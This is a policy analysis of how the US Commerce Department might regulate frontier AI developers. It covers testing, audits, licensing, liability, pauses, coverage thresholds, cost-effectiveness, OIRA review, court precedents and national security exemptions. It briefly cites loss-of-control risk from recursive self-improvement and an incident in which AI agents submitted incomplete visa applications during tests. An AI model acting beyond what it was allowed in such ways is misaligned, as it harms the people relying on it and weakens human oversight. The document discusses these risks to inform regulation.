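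OpenAI has proposed international technical standards but does not want them to serve as licensing, compulsory pre-release review or model approval, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Brakel (2026) takes a stricter position, calling for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive*, a statement from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

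| Option | Risk it mainly addresses | Main cost | Evidence so far | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and disclosure | Dangers that officials do not know about | Staff time | Long use in aviation, where its separate effect is unclear | Americans for Responsible Innovation; Clayton's task force is considering incident reporting |
| Mandatory testing | Misuse, and abilities that developers overlook | Testers and computing time | Testers have found weak safeguards; nobody has measured the harm prevented | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
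| Outside audits | Developers that neglect their own safety plans | Auditors and staff time | Reviews of past airline accidents; Illinois audits start in 2028 | Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act |
| Licensing before release | Dangerous models reaching the public | Delayed products | Only analogies, such as drugs and reactors | Representative Gottheimer comes close, with compulsory examination before release |
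| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | Disasters small enough for someone to pay for | Premiums and lawsuits | Nuclear insurance | The law professor Gabriel Weil, since 2024 |
| Limit or pause on the largest training runs | Loss of control over more capable systems | Forgone benefits | Voluntary pauses of a few weeks in 2026 | Brakel, for limits on recursive self-improvement |

Several of these options come in weaker and stronger forms. In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested that developers should have to pass a government review to be eligible for federal contracts, the Miami Herald reported. Developers could avoid the review by giving up those contracts, so this condition would cost less than a general requirement and probably protect less. Audits also vary in what they cover and who conducts them. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes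 an early draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan that asked licensed auditors to check whether a developer follows its own safety framework and whether the framework is good enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let private auditors take over some of the compliance checks once there are enough good auditors, but would always leave judging the framework itself to the government.

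Another option is to turn existing state laws into a federal one. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes an OpenAI framework that would do this and then override state law. Since the no-action baseline already includes those state laws, copying them would add little cost and little safety. The main benefit would be a single set of rules.

Liability appeals to people who distrust regulators, because developers would choose their own safeguards. Clayton argues that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can address AI harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Strict liability would make a developer pay even if nobody could prove carelessness, and compulsory insurance would ensure that money was available. US nuclear operators have a similar arrangement, in which private insurance and shared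 contributions provide roughly $16 billion per accident. That would cover the $14 billion cost of the example's 1,000-death disaster, but only about 0.1 percent of the cost of the million-death one. Insurers might offer lower premiums to developers with good safeguards, though they have no more data on AI catastrophes than Commerce does.

A pause could have the largest benefit of the six, but it would also have the largest cost. On the example's figures, a year without new models would cost users $600 billion. If the pause removed all the extinction risk from compliant developers and displacement stayed at 0.3, its benefit would be about $720 billion at the higher baseline probability and $90 billion at the lower one. But foreign developers would have a year to catch up, and if displacement rose to 0.5 as a result, the benefit at the higher baseline would fall to about $510 billion, less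 than the cost. A pause may also only postpone the danger unless developers use the time to make later models safer.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* that the leaders of all the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation in September. Clayton has rejected a pause, arguing that other countries would keep developing the technology.

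### Which developers to cover

Commerce could define coverage by computing power, revenue or capability. The department can check computing power before training ends, but developers keep finding ways to train strong models with less of it. Revenue is easy to verify, but a company may build a dangerous model before it sells anything. Capability is the closest measure of the danger, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the rule covers it.

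In a May letter to the White House, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) argued for covering developers instead of individual models. A system's abilities now depend on the underlying model, the computing power it uses and its scaffolding, meaning the software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. According to Index.vn, the group wanted to cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI products.

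The group's August plan uses a narrower test, covering only developers that have started or finished training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent $100 million on training in the past year. The May test could cover a company that earns a lot by selling products built on other people's models. The August test leaves out any developer that gets good results with less computing, so the plan would have the regulator review the computing threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually adopt a definition based on capability.

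In October 2026 the Treasury Department proposed abandoning AI thresholds in a different kind of rule. The proposal would ban US investment in companies tied to China and certain other countries if the companies develop any AI system, whatever its size or purpose. Treasury explained that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models", as Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) reports. Comments on the proposal are due on December 7, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

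Commerce could not sensibly copy this solution, because a safety rule that covers harmless developers makes each of them pay for tests and audits, while an investment ban that covers harmless foreign companies limits where Americans can invest. If 1,000 small developers each spent $5 million a year to comply, the example rule would cost $5 billion more a year and remove hardly any more risk. Treasury's statement better supports combining measures. For example, Commerce could use computing power as a first screen and then test models just below the threshold.

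The analysis should also show the effect of a different threshold. Suppose a threshold of 10²⁵ operations brought 20 more developers under the rule, at $50 million a year each, and raised coverage from 0.6 to 0.65. The rule would cost another $1 billion a year and remove about 0.3 percent more of the total risk.

Commerce would also have to decide whether to cover models that developers use only internally. The example rule requires tests before release, so a developer could run an untested model internally for months. Americans for Responsible Innovation counts internal use as deployment. In the RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn that AI systems doing research inside developers already have access to the developers' most sensitive code, data and models. Excluding internal use matters mostly for loss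 of control, since outside attackers usually need a model they can access.

### Ranking options without a value for extinction

Commerce needs less information to rank its options than to justify any one of them. Cost-effectiveness analysis compares options by their cost per unit of a result, such as a death avoided, without putting a dollar value on that result. Circular A-4 calls for it in major health and safety rules. In a memo to agencies, OMB described the greater emphasis on it as one of the circular's significant changes.

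If an option costs *C* a year and removes a share *s* of the baseline risk, its yearly benefit is:

*B* = *s* × *p* × *L*

The baseline probability *p* and the loss from a catastrophe *L* are the same for every option that addresses the same risk, so Commerce can rank those options by *C*/*s*, the cost of each option divided by the share of the risk it removes. Superforecasters and AI experts would get the same ranking if they agreed on the costs and on how much of the risk each option removes compared with the others.

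Suppose the looser, audit-based version of the rule costs $2 billion a year and removes 3 percent of the risk, a little less than the example rule's 3.8 percent because Commerce can't hold a model back. Adding licensing removes a further 1 percent of the baseline risk and costs $20 billion more a year, which is what users would lose if licensing delayed every new model by about 12 days. The last two rows count only US deaths from extinction.

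| | Audits | Added by licensing | Audits with licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $2 billion | $20 billion | $22 billion |
| Share of the risk removed | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Cost per 1% of the risk removed | $0.67 billion | $20 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Cost per death avoided, lower baseline | $3.9 million | $118 million | $32 million |
| Cost per death avoided, higher baseline | $0.5 million | $14.7 million | $4.0 million |

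Licensing costs 30 times as much as audits for each 1 percent reduction in risk. Lowering the computing threshold would be a much better way to reduce risk further, at about $3 billion per 1 percent.

The table also shows why agencies should estimate the costs and benefits of each step under the circular. At the higher baseline, audits with licensing cost $4.0 million per death avoided, well below the $14 million value of a statistical life, so the package passes. The licensing step alone costs $14.7 million per death avoided, so it narrowly fails.

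Leaving out a middle option can make a strict one look better than it is. If the example rule's power to delay releases costs $1 billion a year in forgone benefits, the rule costs $3 billion and removes 3.8 percent of the risk. Moving from the rule to licensing costs another $19 billion and removes another 0.2 percent of the risk, which works out to $95 billion per 1 percent.

This method works less well when the options address different risks. Securing model weights mainly prevents theft and misuse, while limiting training runs mainly prevents loss of control. If each removed 10 percent of its own risk at the same cost, Commerce would have to judge which risk has the higher expected death toll. It would need only the ratio between the two tolls, but forecasters disagree about that too.

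The Center for Effective Government objected that cost-effectiveness tests often favor the least protective option, because each further gain in safety tends to cost more. That objection applies here. If incident reporting cost $10 million a year and removed 0.05 percent of the risk, its cost per 1 percent would be $200 million, less than a third of the figure for audits, but nearly all the risk would remain. Commerce can use cost-effectiveness to choose which step to take next, but to decide when to stop, it still needs a value for the deaths avoided or a target set by Congress.

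### Starting with information

An information-gathering rule would be the easiest first step to defend, because it costs little and can be worthwhile even if it doesn't directly prevent harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation modeled its disclosure plan on the reports that public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Covered developers would report every quarter on how they use AI in their own AI research, and again within four business days of a material change.

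Each filing would rely mainly on figures that an examiner can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous research and the share of the resulting work that a person reviews. The filings would stay confidential, but the government would publish a yearly summary. It could penalize a developer for knowingly lying, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covered the group's framework in October, while Clayton's task force was at work.

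Officials lack this information today. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much research developers have automated, or on how much AI-generated ideas improve their models. The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* puts transparency first among 23 measures. It also recommends that Congress give the Commerce Department's AI testing center at least $84 million a year. The government would gain little from the filings without enough staff to read them.

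Suppose the filings cost developers $50 million a year. At the lower baseline, licensing would cost $20 billion a year and prevent only $2.4 billion of expected harm, a net loss of $17.6 billion. The filings would pay for themselves if they had a 1 in 350 chance of keeping Commerce from imposing licensing in that case, so someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated also has a reason to support them. At $50 million a year, the rule would also fall below the $100 million threshold, so Commerce might not need a full analysis, although OIRA could still review it.

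The main objection is that the information may come too late. Sarma and colleagues warn that the window for oversight is shrinking, and by September 2026 Anthropic was saying that AI led more than a quarter of its research and development. If Commerce started work on a reporting rule in 2027, it might receive the first filings in 2029, study them for a year and then need two more years for a second rule. Audits would then begin in 2032 instead of 2029. On the figures in the table, that delay would cost the public about $15 billion at the lower baseline and $165 billion at the higher one. Quarterly reports could also be out of date when they arrive, because even in the mildest case that Hyperdimensional considers, automated research leads to noticeably better models every month or two.

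Commerce could avoid most of this loss by delaying only licensing, the expensive step. It would require reporting and audits from the start and use what it learned to decide on licensing. Or it could write licensing into the first rule, to take effect once the filings showed, for example, that AI systems were doing more than half of a developer's research without human review. Commerce would then need no second rulemaking, but it would have to analyze the cost of licensing in advance and defend its choice of trigger. That choice would be difficult because researchers are still working out how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, a question Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* addresses.

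Americans for Responsible Innovation instead proposes giving senior officials an emergency power to halt development or use of a model. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the regime would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The power costs little while nobody uses it. It would help most if a dangerous system first showed signs of trouble inside the company, and much less against a terrorist who gave no warning.

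## How OIRA and the courts would test the analysis

Whichever option Commerce chose, it would have to defend its analysis to OIRA and then, very probably, to a court. OIRA can block a rule that conflicts with the president's policies, even if the analysis is good. Judges are not supposed to reject a rule because they dislike the policy, but several courts have recently struck down rules because agencies could not support the benefits they claimed. This objection would be strongest against the example rule's estimate of how well the required safeguards work.

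### What OIRA can do

An agency generally can't publish a significant rule until OIRA approves it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA)* (2025), the office has a staff of about 58, down from 90 in 1981, to test the analysis and check drafts against the president's policies.

The most common outcome of OIRA review is approval with changes, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*. OIRA can also approve a draft unchanged or return it with a letter of objections, and the agency can withdraw it. Dudley reported in 2022 that agencies had withdrawn about 6 percent of the rules they submitted and that OIRA had returned fewer than 1 percent.

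These figures understate OIRA's influence, because an agency that expects OIRA to object may weaken or drop a rule before submitting it. The number of returns also depends on who runs the office. OIRA sent back 14 rules in 2001, under President George W. Bush, but only four in 2002 and no more than two in any later year of his presidency. The Congressional Research Service (2004) said OIRA had become a "gatekeeper" again in that period, after acting more as a "counselor" to agencies under Clinton.

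OIRA can also delay a rule well beyond the usual 90 days, because Executive Order 12866 sets no maximum length for an extension that the agency's head requests. A cabinet secretary would find it hard to refuse if the White House suggested requesting one.

In reviewing the example rule, OIRA would most likely focus on Commerce's power to delay releases, since forgone benefits largely determine whether the rule is worth its cost. It might ask Commerce to limit each delay to 30 days or to remove the power. Commerce would need OIRA's separate approval for the incident reports under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, which requires OIRA to decide whether an agency needs the information and can use it. OIRA approves the vast majority of these requests.

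### Whether a weak analysis would stop the rule

In 2024, a researcher reviewed published work and interviewed a few administrative lawyers, including a former OIRA adviser, and concluded that cost-benefit analysis probably wouldn't stop frontier AI rules. The main reason was that a White House that wants a rule usually gets it, even if OIRA's economists object. The evidence was thin, as the researcher admitted, with many judgments resting on two to four sources and some on only one.

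Other research suggests that OIRA often accepts weak analyses. Cecot and Hahn examined 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018 and found that only 37 came with figures for at least some costs and some benefits. A few pages of general description give OIRA's staff little basis for asking an agency to loosen a particular requirement. A detailed analysis gives them a stronger basis, so Commerce could weaken its own position by estimating forgone benefits carefully. Omitting those benefits would still be unwise, because developers would raise them in their comments and again in court.

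The researcher wrote under President Biden, whose OIRA was fairly friendly to regulation. The finding about political will is still plausible, but under President Trump it works against the rule. The White House has rejected mandatory licensing of AI models, and a good analysis would be unlikely to change that position. Agencies also now face the cap on regulatory costs. The next president could reverse both policies, and OIRA might then approve the same analysis with few changes.

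Congress has also become a greater danger to new rules. *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* (Graham and Noe 2026) reports that Congress used the Congressional Review Act to cancel only one rule in the 20 years after 1996, but that President Trump signed 22 resolutions canceling rules between his return to office and early February 2026. Cost-benefit analysis has no formal role in these votes. If Congress canceled the example rule, Commerce could not reissue it in substantially the same form without new legislation, even with better evidence.

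### A review that starts with the risk

OIRA reviews the rules that agencies send it, but they don't have to send it an analysis when they decide not to regulate. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, argues that this is the main reason cost-benefit analysis has done little about catastrophes, since government inaction is more likely than government action to make them worse. He argues that agencies neglect these risks because often no agency is clearly responsible for them, most of the people at risk can't vote because they live abroad or have not been born, and people reason badly about very small probabilities.

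Livermore proposes that the president order a government-wide review of catastrophic risks. OIRA would lead the review with a group drawn from other agencies and take public comments at least once. The reviewers would look for new rules, research funding, legislation and other measures whose benefits justify their costs. After working through the backlog of neglected risks, they would update the review regularly.

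OIRA has occasionally prompted agencies to act. Under George W. Bush, it sent about a dozen public letters asking agencies to consider particular measures. In one, it urged the Food and Drug Administration to move ahead with trans fat labels. Under President Obama, agencies reviewed their existing rules at OIRA's direction and found several hundred possible changes that were expected to save billions of dollars. Livermore concedes that this work may have taken staff away from more valuable projects, and says OIRA would need more money and people for the review he proposes because it already struggles with its normal work.

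President Trump's Super Intelligence Force covers some of this for AI, but OIRA doesn't lead it. An OIRA-led review would help most with getting a rule started. Livermore considers the main obstacles institutional, not methodological, which is persuasive for risks that no agency has to address. Once Congress had told Commerce to write a rule, the main obstacle would be the lack of evidence that the rule works. The review could also help provide that evidence if it funded research on safeguards several years before Commerce needed the results.

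### How judges treat uncertain benefits

Developers can't sue over a departure from Circular A-4, so they would sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts to set aside rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges ask whether the agency considered the relevant factors and whether its reasons fit its evidence, and they apply the same standard to any cost-benefit analysis the agency relied on. Richard Revesz and Michael Livermore wrote in 2020 that a typical administration wins about 70 percent of challenges to its rules, though most challenges concern procedure or legal authority rather than economics.

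The most helpful precedent for Commerce is probably *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing harmful, although nobody had yet built a permanent repository. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the use of this assumption. The commission had disclosed the uncertainty and offset the assumption with cautious estimates elsewhere. The Court also said judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions in its field "at the frontiers of science".

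Commerce could use this case to defend a range for the baseline probability if it explained why experts disagree. But its AI staff have a much shorter record than the commission's nuclear engineers had in 1983, so a judge might defer to them less. The same deference would protect a later administration that repealed the rule because it considered the risk negligible, if it explained its decision carefully.

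Another Supreme Court case, *Industrial Union v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), suggests how large a risk has to be to justify a rule. The leading opinion said the Labor Department had to show a significant risk before it could tighten its limit on benzene, a chemical that causes cancer. As illustrations, it said that a 1 in a billion chance of death clearly would not be significant, while a reasonable person might well consider 1 in 1,000 significant. At the example's lower baseline probability, the risk of extinction is 1 in 20,000 a year, which adds up to about 1 in 450 over a 45-year working life. The opinion interpreted a workplace safety statute, so it would guide a court in an AI case but not bind it.

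Courts have been less forgiving about weak evidence that a rule works. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down a rule that helped large, long-term shareholders nominate company directors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had claimed that the rule would improve companies' performance. The court found that the SEC had relied on two unpersuasive studies, given too little weight to contrary evidence, and failed to estimate what companies would spend opposing the nominees. Commerce would run the same risk if it cited a study in which safeguards worked well but ignored the trial in which AI made no measurable difference to novices.

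An agency doesn't have to quantify every benefit. In *Investment Company Institute v. CFTC* (2013), the same appeals court upheld a rule requiring certain investment funds to register and supply data, partly to help prevent financial crises. The regulator had not put a number on that benefit, and the court wrote that "the law does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable". Sunstein later argued that even a $600 million rule should survive if it reduces the risk of a financial crisis by an unquantifiable amount, though he advised agencies to include a break-even analysis. His argument helps Commerce because extinction is much worse than a financial crisis. But judges may be less willing to accept a benefit from preventing something that, unlike a financial crisis, has never happened.

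The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, took a stricter view in *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023). The SEC had required companies to disclose more about why and when they bought back their own shares, and said it couldn't quantify many of the rule's effects. The court found that the SEC had not adequately considered the methods business groups suggested for quantifying them, and had not shown that improperly motivated buybacks were a real problem. It gave the SEC 30 days to correct the rule and canceled it when the SEC did not. The Commerce Department could therefore describe some benefits in words, but only after explaining why each method that commenters proposed would not work.

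### What Congress can settle in the statute

Congress can decide how much an agency's cost-benefit analysis matters in court by telling the agency to weigh costs or to ignore them. Small differences in statutory wording have had large effects.

| Statutory wording | Ruling | How the agency must treat costs |
|---|---|---|
| Air standards "requisite to protect the public health" | *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001) | It may not consider them |
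| Worker protection "to the extent feasible" | *American Textile v. Donovan* (1981) | It asks whether the industry can bear them, without balancing them against benefits |
| "Best technology available", with no mention of costs | *Entergy v. Riverkeeper* (2009) | It may compare them with benefits |
| Power plant rules if "appropriate and necessary" | *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) | It must consider them |
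| Fishery rules that are "necessary and appropriate" | *Mexican Gulf Fishing v. Commerce* (Fifth Circuit, 2023) | It must show that benefits reasonably outweigh them |

In *Michigan*, EPA had decided to regulate mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants without considering costs at that stage. It later estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year, while the benefits it could quantify from reducing those pollutants were only $4 million to $6 million a year. The Supreme Court held that a rule is not "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good. But it did not require a formal analysis with a dollar value for every effect, so an agency can still count benefits it has not monetized. The Court also said that any disadvantage can count as a cost. Under a statute with similar wording, Commerce would probably have to consider the benefits lost when releases are delayed,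 as well as developers' compliance spending.

A statute modeled on the one in *Whitman* would protect the rule much better. If Congress told Commerce to set whatever requirements are needed to protect the public from catastrophic loss of life, a developer could not win by arguing that the requirements cost too much. OIRA would still receive a regulatory impact analysis, as it does for EPA's air standards, but Commerce could not use costs to choose the level of protection. But Commerce would also have to ignore real harm, such as cures delayed because it held back a useful model.

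Congress could also write the main duties into the statute. If the statute required a yearly audit, a court could not strike down that requirement on the ground that Commerce had failed to prove that audits work. Commerce would have to defend only the choices the statute left to it. Congress could send all challenges to the appeals court in Washington, as it did for national air standards, so that developers could not choose a friendlier court.

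The statute's exact wording has mattered more since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Under the earlier *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now find the best reading themselves. If the AI statute did not mention costs, a court would decide whether Commerce had to weigh them, and would give Commerce's view less weight than before. The ruling did not end deference to agencies on facts and predictions, so *Baltimore Gas* still applies.

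Graham and Noe, who both worked at OIRA under George W. Bush, argue that *Loper Bright* makes cost-benefit analysis necessary, partly because the Court twice cited *Michigan*. Their claim seems to go further than the opinion, which decided who interprets statutes and did not require agencies to do such an analysis. But some lower courts are already moving toward requiring it.

### Rulings from 2025 and 2026

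The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas is the ruling that should worry Commerce most. It struck down a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule that expanded the form companies file before large mergers. The rule raised the average time to complete the form from 37 hours to 105, at a total extra cost of about $139 million a year. The FTC said the new form would catch illegal mergers and save its staff time.

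The judge repeatedly asked the FTC's lawyer to name one illegal merger in the old form's 46 years that the new form would have prevented, and the lawyer could not. The FTC had cited a study of hospital mergers that later raised prices. But the old form had led the agency to investigate those mergers, which went ahead for other reasons, such as weak evidence or a lack of resources. The FTC also cited its own experience, without naming any mergers or saying what information it had lacked.

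The FTC called the demand for a past example "insanely lofty". The judge replied that the agency had set this standard itself by claiming that the form would catch harmful mergers it would otherwise have missed. He accepted that the law did not require a strict cost-benefit analysis, but found no evidence for the main benefit. He also faulted the FTC for not explaining why it rejected cheaper options, such as asking for more information only in the few cases that needed it.

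Commerce can't name an AI catastrophe that its rule would have prevented. It would be safer to claim only that the rule makes one less likely, and to explain how. Commerce would also have to answer the objection about cheaper options, for example by showing why the rule requires testing every covered model and not just those that raise concerns.

The US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas relied heavily on *Mexican Gulf Fishing*, a case the Commerce Department lost. The department had required charter fishing boats to carry tracking devices that cost $3,000 plus monthly fees. The Fifth Circuit found almost no benefit, because the government already received similar information in other ways. A developer could make the same argument about federal incident reporting if California, New York and Illinois already collect such reports.

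In another Texas case, *Kansas Natural Resource Coalition v. Fish and Wildlife Service* (2025), a federal court struck down a wildlife protection rule because the agency had not weighed costs against benefits. The statute allowed rules that were "necessary and advisable". This ruling and the merger ruling both came from trial courts, whose decisions do not bind other judges, and both depended on the wording of the statute. The FTC has appealed the merger ruling, but *FTC Reverts to Old HSR Form After Fifth Circuit Denial* (Bromley, English and Todaro, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit refused to restore the new form while the appeal proceeds.

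Even so, one trial judge can stop a rule for the whole country. In the merger case, the judge canceled the form for every company, not just members of the groups that sued. One of those groups was the chamber of commerce of Longview, in East Texas. AI developers could probably bring their case in the same court through a local business group with an affected member, unless Congress had assigned such cases to another court.

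### Following the effectiveness estimate into court

The example's 10 percent effectiveness depends on how often testers find serious dangers, how often someone acts on the findings, and how often the remedy works. An OIRA economist would ask for the evidence behind each figure. Commerce has some evidence on what testers find, but no good data on the other two.

OIRA would probably ask for the result with an effectiveness of 2 percent. At the lower baseline probability, the rule's benefit would then fall slightly short of its compliance cost. Commerce might be tempted to remove the number and say only that testing improves safety. A supportive White House might accept that, but in court the rule would rest on the kind of unsupported claim that lost the FTC its case.

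After Commerce published the proposal, a trade association might submit a report and argue that the true figure is close to zero. It could cite the laboratory trial with novices and point out that the Illinois audits already catch some of the same failures. It might also suggest that Commerce check, for each of the 2026 incidents, whether the rule would have prevented it. Commerce would have to answer each point. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court put an air pollution rule on hold because EPA had probably failed to respond adequately to an important objection in the comments.

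If the association sued, a judge might ask Commerce for a single incident that the rule would have stopped. Anthropic's agents submitted their incomplete visa applications during tests, so if Commerce cited that incident, a developer could argue that requiring more tests would not have helped. An incident in which a developer released a model despite a warning from its own testers would be much stronger evidence.

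Courts normally judge a rule by the evidence and reasons the agency had when it issued the rule, so Commerce would have to build its record before then. It could publish experts' estimates for each requirement and the experts' reasons for them. To reduce hindsight bias in its review of past incidents, it could mix in similar cases in which nothing went wrong and ask outside reviewers what the required tests would have found, without telling them how each case ended.

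Commerce should also avoid claiming more precision than it needs. At the lower baseline, the rule's benefits cover its $2 billion compliance cost if the measures remove at least 2.2 percent of the risk, and they cover a total cost of $3 billion at 3.3 percent. Commerce could more easily defend a finding that the reduction is probably above 3.3 percent than a finding that it is 10 percent. At a total cost of $12 billion, the measures would have to remove 13 percent of the risk, which is more than Commerce's central estimate.

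The power to delay releases should therefore have its own analysis and its own section in the rule. Commerce should state that the other requirements would remain in force if a court struck that section down, and explain how they would work without it. A court that found too little evidence for the delays could then strike down that power and leave the testing, audit, security and reporting requirements in place.

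## Rules issued on national security grounds

Commerce could avoid some of these tests by issuing its rule on national security grounds. Four exemptions exist, each removing different steps, and people often confuse them because their wording overlaps. The example rule fits most of them poorly because it governs American companies selling mostly civilian products. Since June 2026, the executive branch has also influenced the timing of frontier model releases without issuing a public rule, mainly by asking developers to cooperate.

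### Four exemptions

Executive Order 12866 defines "rule" to exclude rules that "pertain to a military or foreign affairs function of the United States". An agency issuing such a rule doesn't have to send it to OIRA or write a regulatory impact analysis, so Circular A-4 doesn't apply. But the exemption doesn't cover rules on "the import or export of non-defense articles and services". Most AI chips are commercial products, so the order normally still covers export rules for them.

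A similar exemption in the Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency issue a final rule without first proposing it for notice and comment. The exemption applies only "to the extent that there is involved" a military or foreign affairs function, so an agency can't exempt a whole rule because one part concerns foreign affairs. Companies can still sue and argue that the rule is arbitrary.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts Commerce's work under the act from sections 551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706 of title 5. Section 553 covers notice and comment, and sections 701 to 706 cover judicial review. A company can still claim that an export rule violates the Constitution or, in extreme cases, that Commerce had no power to issue it. But it can't challenge the rule as "arbitrary or capricious", the basis for most successful challenges to weak analysis.

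Executive Order 14192, which requires ten repeals for each new rule and caps costs, has the broadest wording of the four and is the only one that mentions national security by name. It exempts rules issued for a "military, national security, homeland security, foreign affairs, or immigration-related function".

| Exemption | OIRA review and full analysis | Notice and comment | Lawsuits under the Administrative Procedure Act | Repeals and cost cap |
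|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 12866 | Removes, except for trade in non-defense goods and services | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Administrative Procedure Act | Keeps | Removes | Keeps | Keeps |
| Export Control Reform Act | Keeps | Removes | Removes | Keeps |
| Executive Order 14192 | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Removes |

A rule on exporting commercial chips can avoid public comment and most lawsuits, but in principle it still needs OIRA review. OIRA's economists may be the only outsiders able to demand a better analysis before the rule takes effect, but in practice they may not get to review it. The entry for the Federal Register's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a Commerce Department rule on chip exports, classes it as "Substantive, Nonsignificant". OIRA doesn't normally review rules in that class, and they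 don't need a full analysis.

### Four recent measures

Commerce and the Treasury have issued or proposed four measures since 2024 that show how agencies use these routes for AI.

| Measure | Authority | Public comment | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reporting proposal, September 2024 | Defense Production Act | 30 days, before any final rule | Never became final |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Export Control Reform Act | 120 days, after the rule took effect | No longer in force |
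| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Export Control Reform Act | 60 days, after the rule took effect | Comments due January 19 |
| Outbound investment proposal, October 2026 | COINS Act of 2025 | Six weeks, before any final rule | Comments due December 7 |

The reporting proposal would have applied to domestic developers, so it is the closest of the four to the example rule. It relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information about industries that matter for defense. The act exempts rules issued under it from the usual rulemaking procedure, but an agency must normally still take comments for at least 30 days, and Commerce allowed 30. Commerce mainly estimated the paperwork the proposal would require, and it does not appear to have put a dollar value on what the government would learn from the reports.

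The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers that determined how many advanced chips they could buy, and it required licenses to send the weights of the most capable closed models abroad. Commerce issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers comments. It skipped the proposal stage under the export exemption, as it routinely does for chip rules. For such rules, Commerce usually counts the extra license applications and the hours they take to complete, and it justifies the controls qualitatively. It generally assigns no dollar value to the benefit to national security or the sales lost to foreign competitors, which are the two largest items in any full comparison of costs and benefits.

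In November 2026, Commerce replaced the Diffusion Rule with a rule on remote access. It addresses Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in data centers outside China when they can't import them. According to National Law Review (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that gives companies based in China or certain other countries more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing speed. That limit is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to five countries where officials fear smuggling, including Malaysia and Singapore.

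The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The council and OIRA are both part of the White House, so OIRA would have had little room to object even if it reviewed the rule closely.

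Neither the announcement nor two detailed summaries by lawyers mention an estimate of the rule's costs or benefits. That is only weak evidence that Commerce gave none, but any estimate would have been difficult because most of the cost depends on how many license applications officials refuse. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) lists how officials will judge those applications among the questions the rule leaves open. Data centers already serving Chinese companies have 90 days from the effective date to get a license. That deadline falls about a month after comments close, so Commerce would have little time to use the comments to revise the rule for these data centers.

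The Treasury has been more cautious about procedure. Its proposed ban on US investment in Chinese AI companies concerns money going abroad, so the ban has a fairly good claim to the foreign affairs exemptions. Its claim under Executive Order 12866 is stronger than the one Commerce has for chips, because an investment is not obviously an export of goods or services. The Treasury still published a proposal and, as Holland & Knight notes, asked for alternatives with the same goal.

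The Treasury can compare the ban with its current rules, which prohibit some AI investments, require investors only to notify the government of others, and leave the rest unrestricted. Under Circular A-4, it would estimate how much more security a complete ban would provide than these tiers, and how much more it would cost in lost returns. The Treasury's stated reason for dropping the tiers is that no threshold reliably identifies advanced models. That makes the tiers hard to define, but it doesn't establish whether the wider ban is worth its cost.

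### Which exemptions the example rule could use

The military exemption from public comment would probably fail in court. In *Independent Guard Association v. O'Leary* (1995), the Energy Department had skipped public comment on a rule for civilian guards at a nuclear weapons test site. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the guards were not performing a military function. Testing a commercial chatbot is less military than guarding a weapons site, so it is unlikely to qualify, even if the armed forces buy the same model.

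The foreign affairs exemption is a little more promising. Several courts have allowed it only where public rulemaking would have "definitely undesirable international consequences", which is hard to show for an audit of a US company. In March 2025, however, Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that all efforts to control the movement of people, goods, services, data and technology across US borders are a foreign affairs function. Commerce could cite this declaration to support a limit on foreign access to a model. The declaration would not help with tests that a developer must run before selling to Americans, and judges do not have to accept it.

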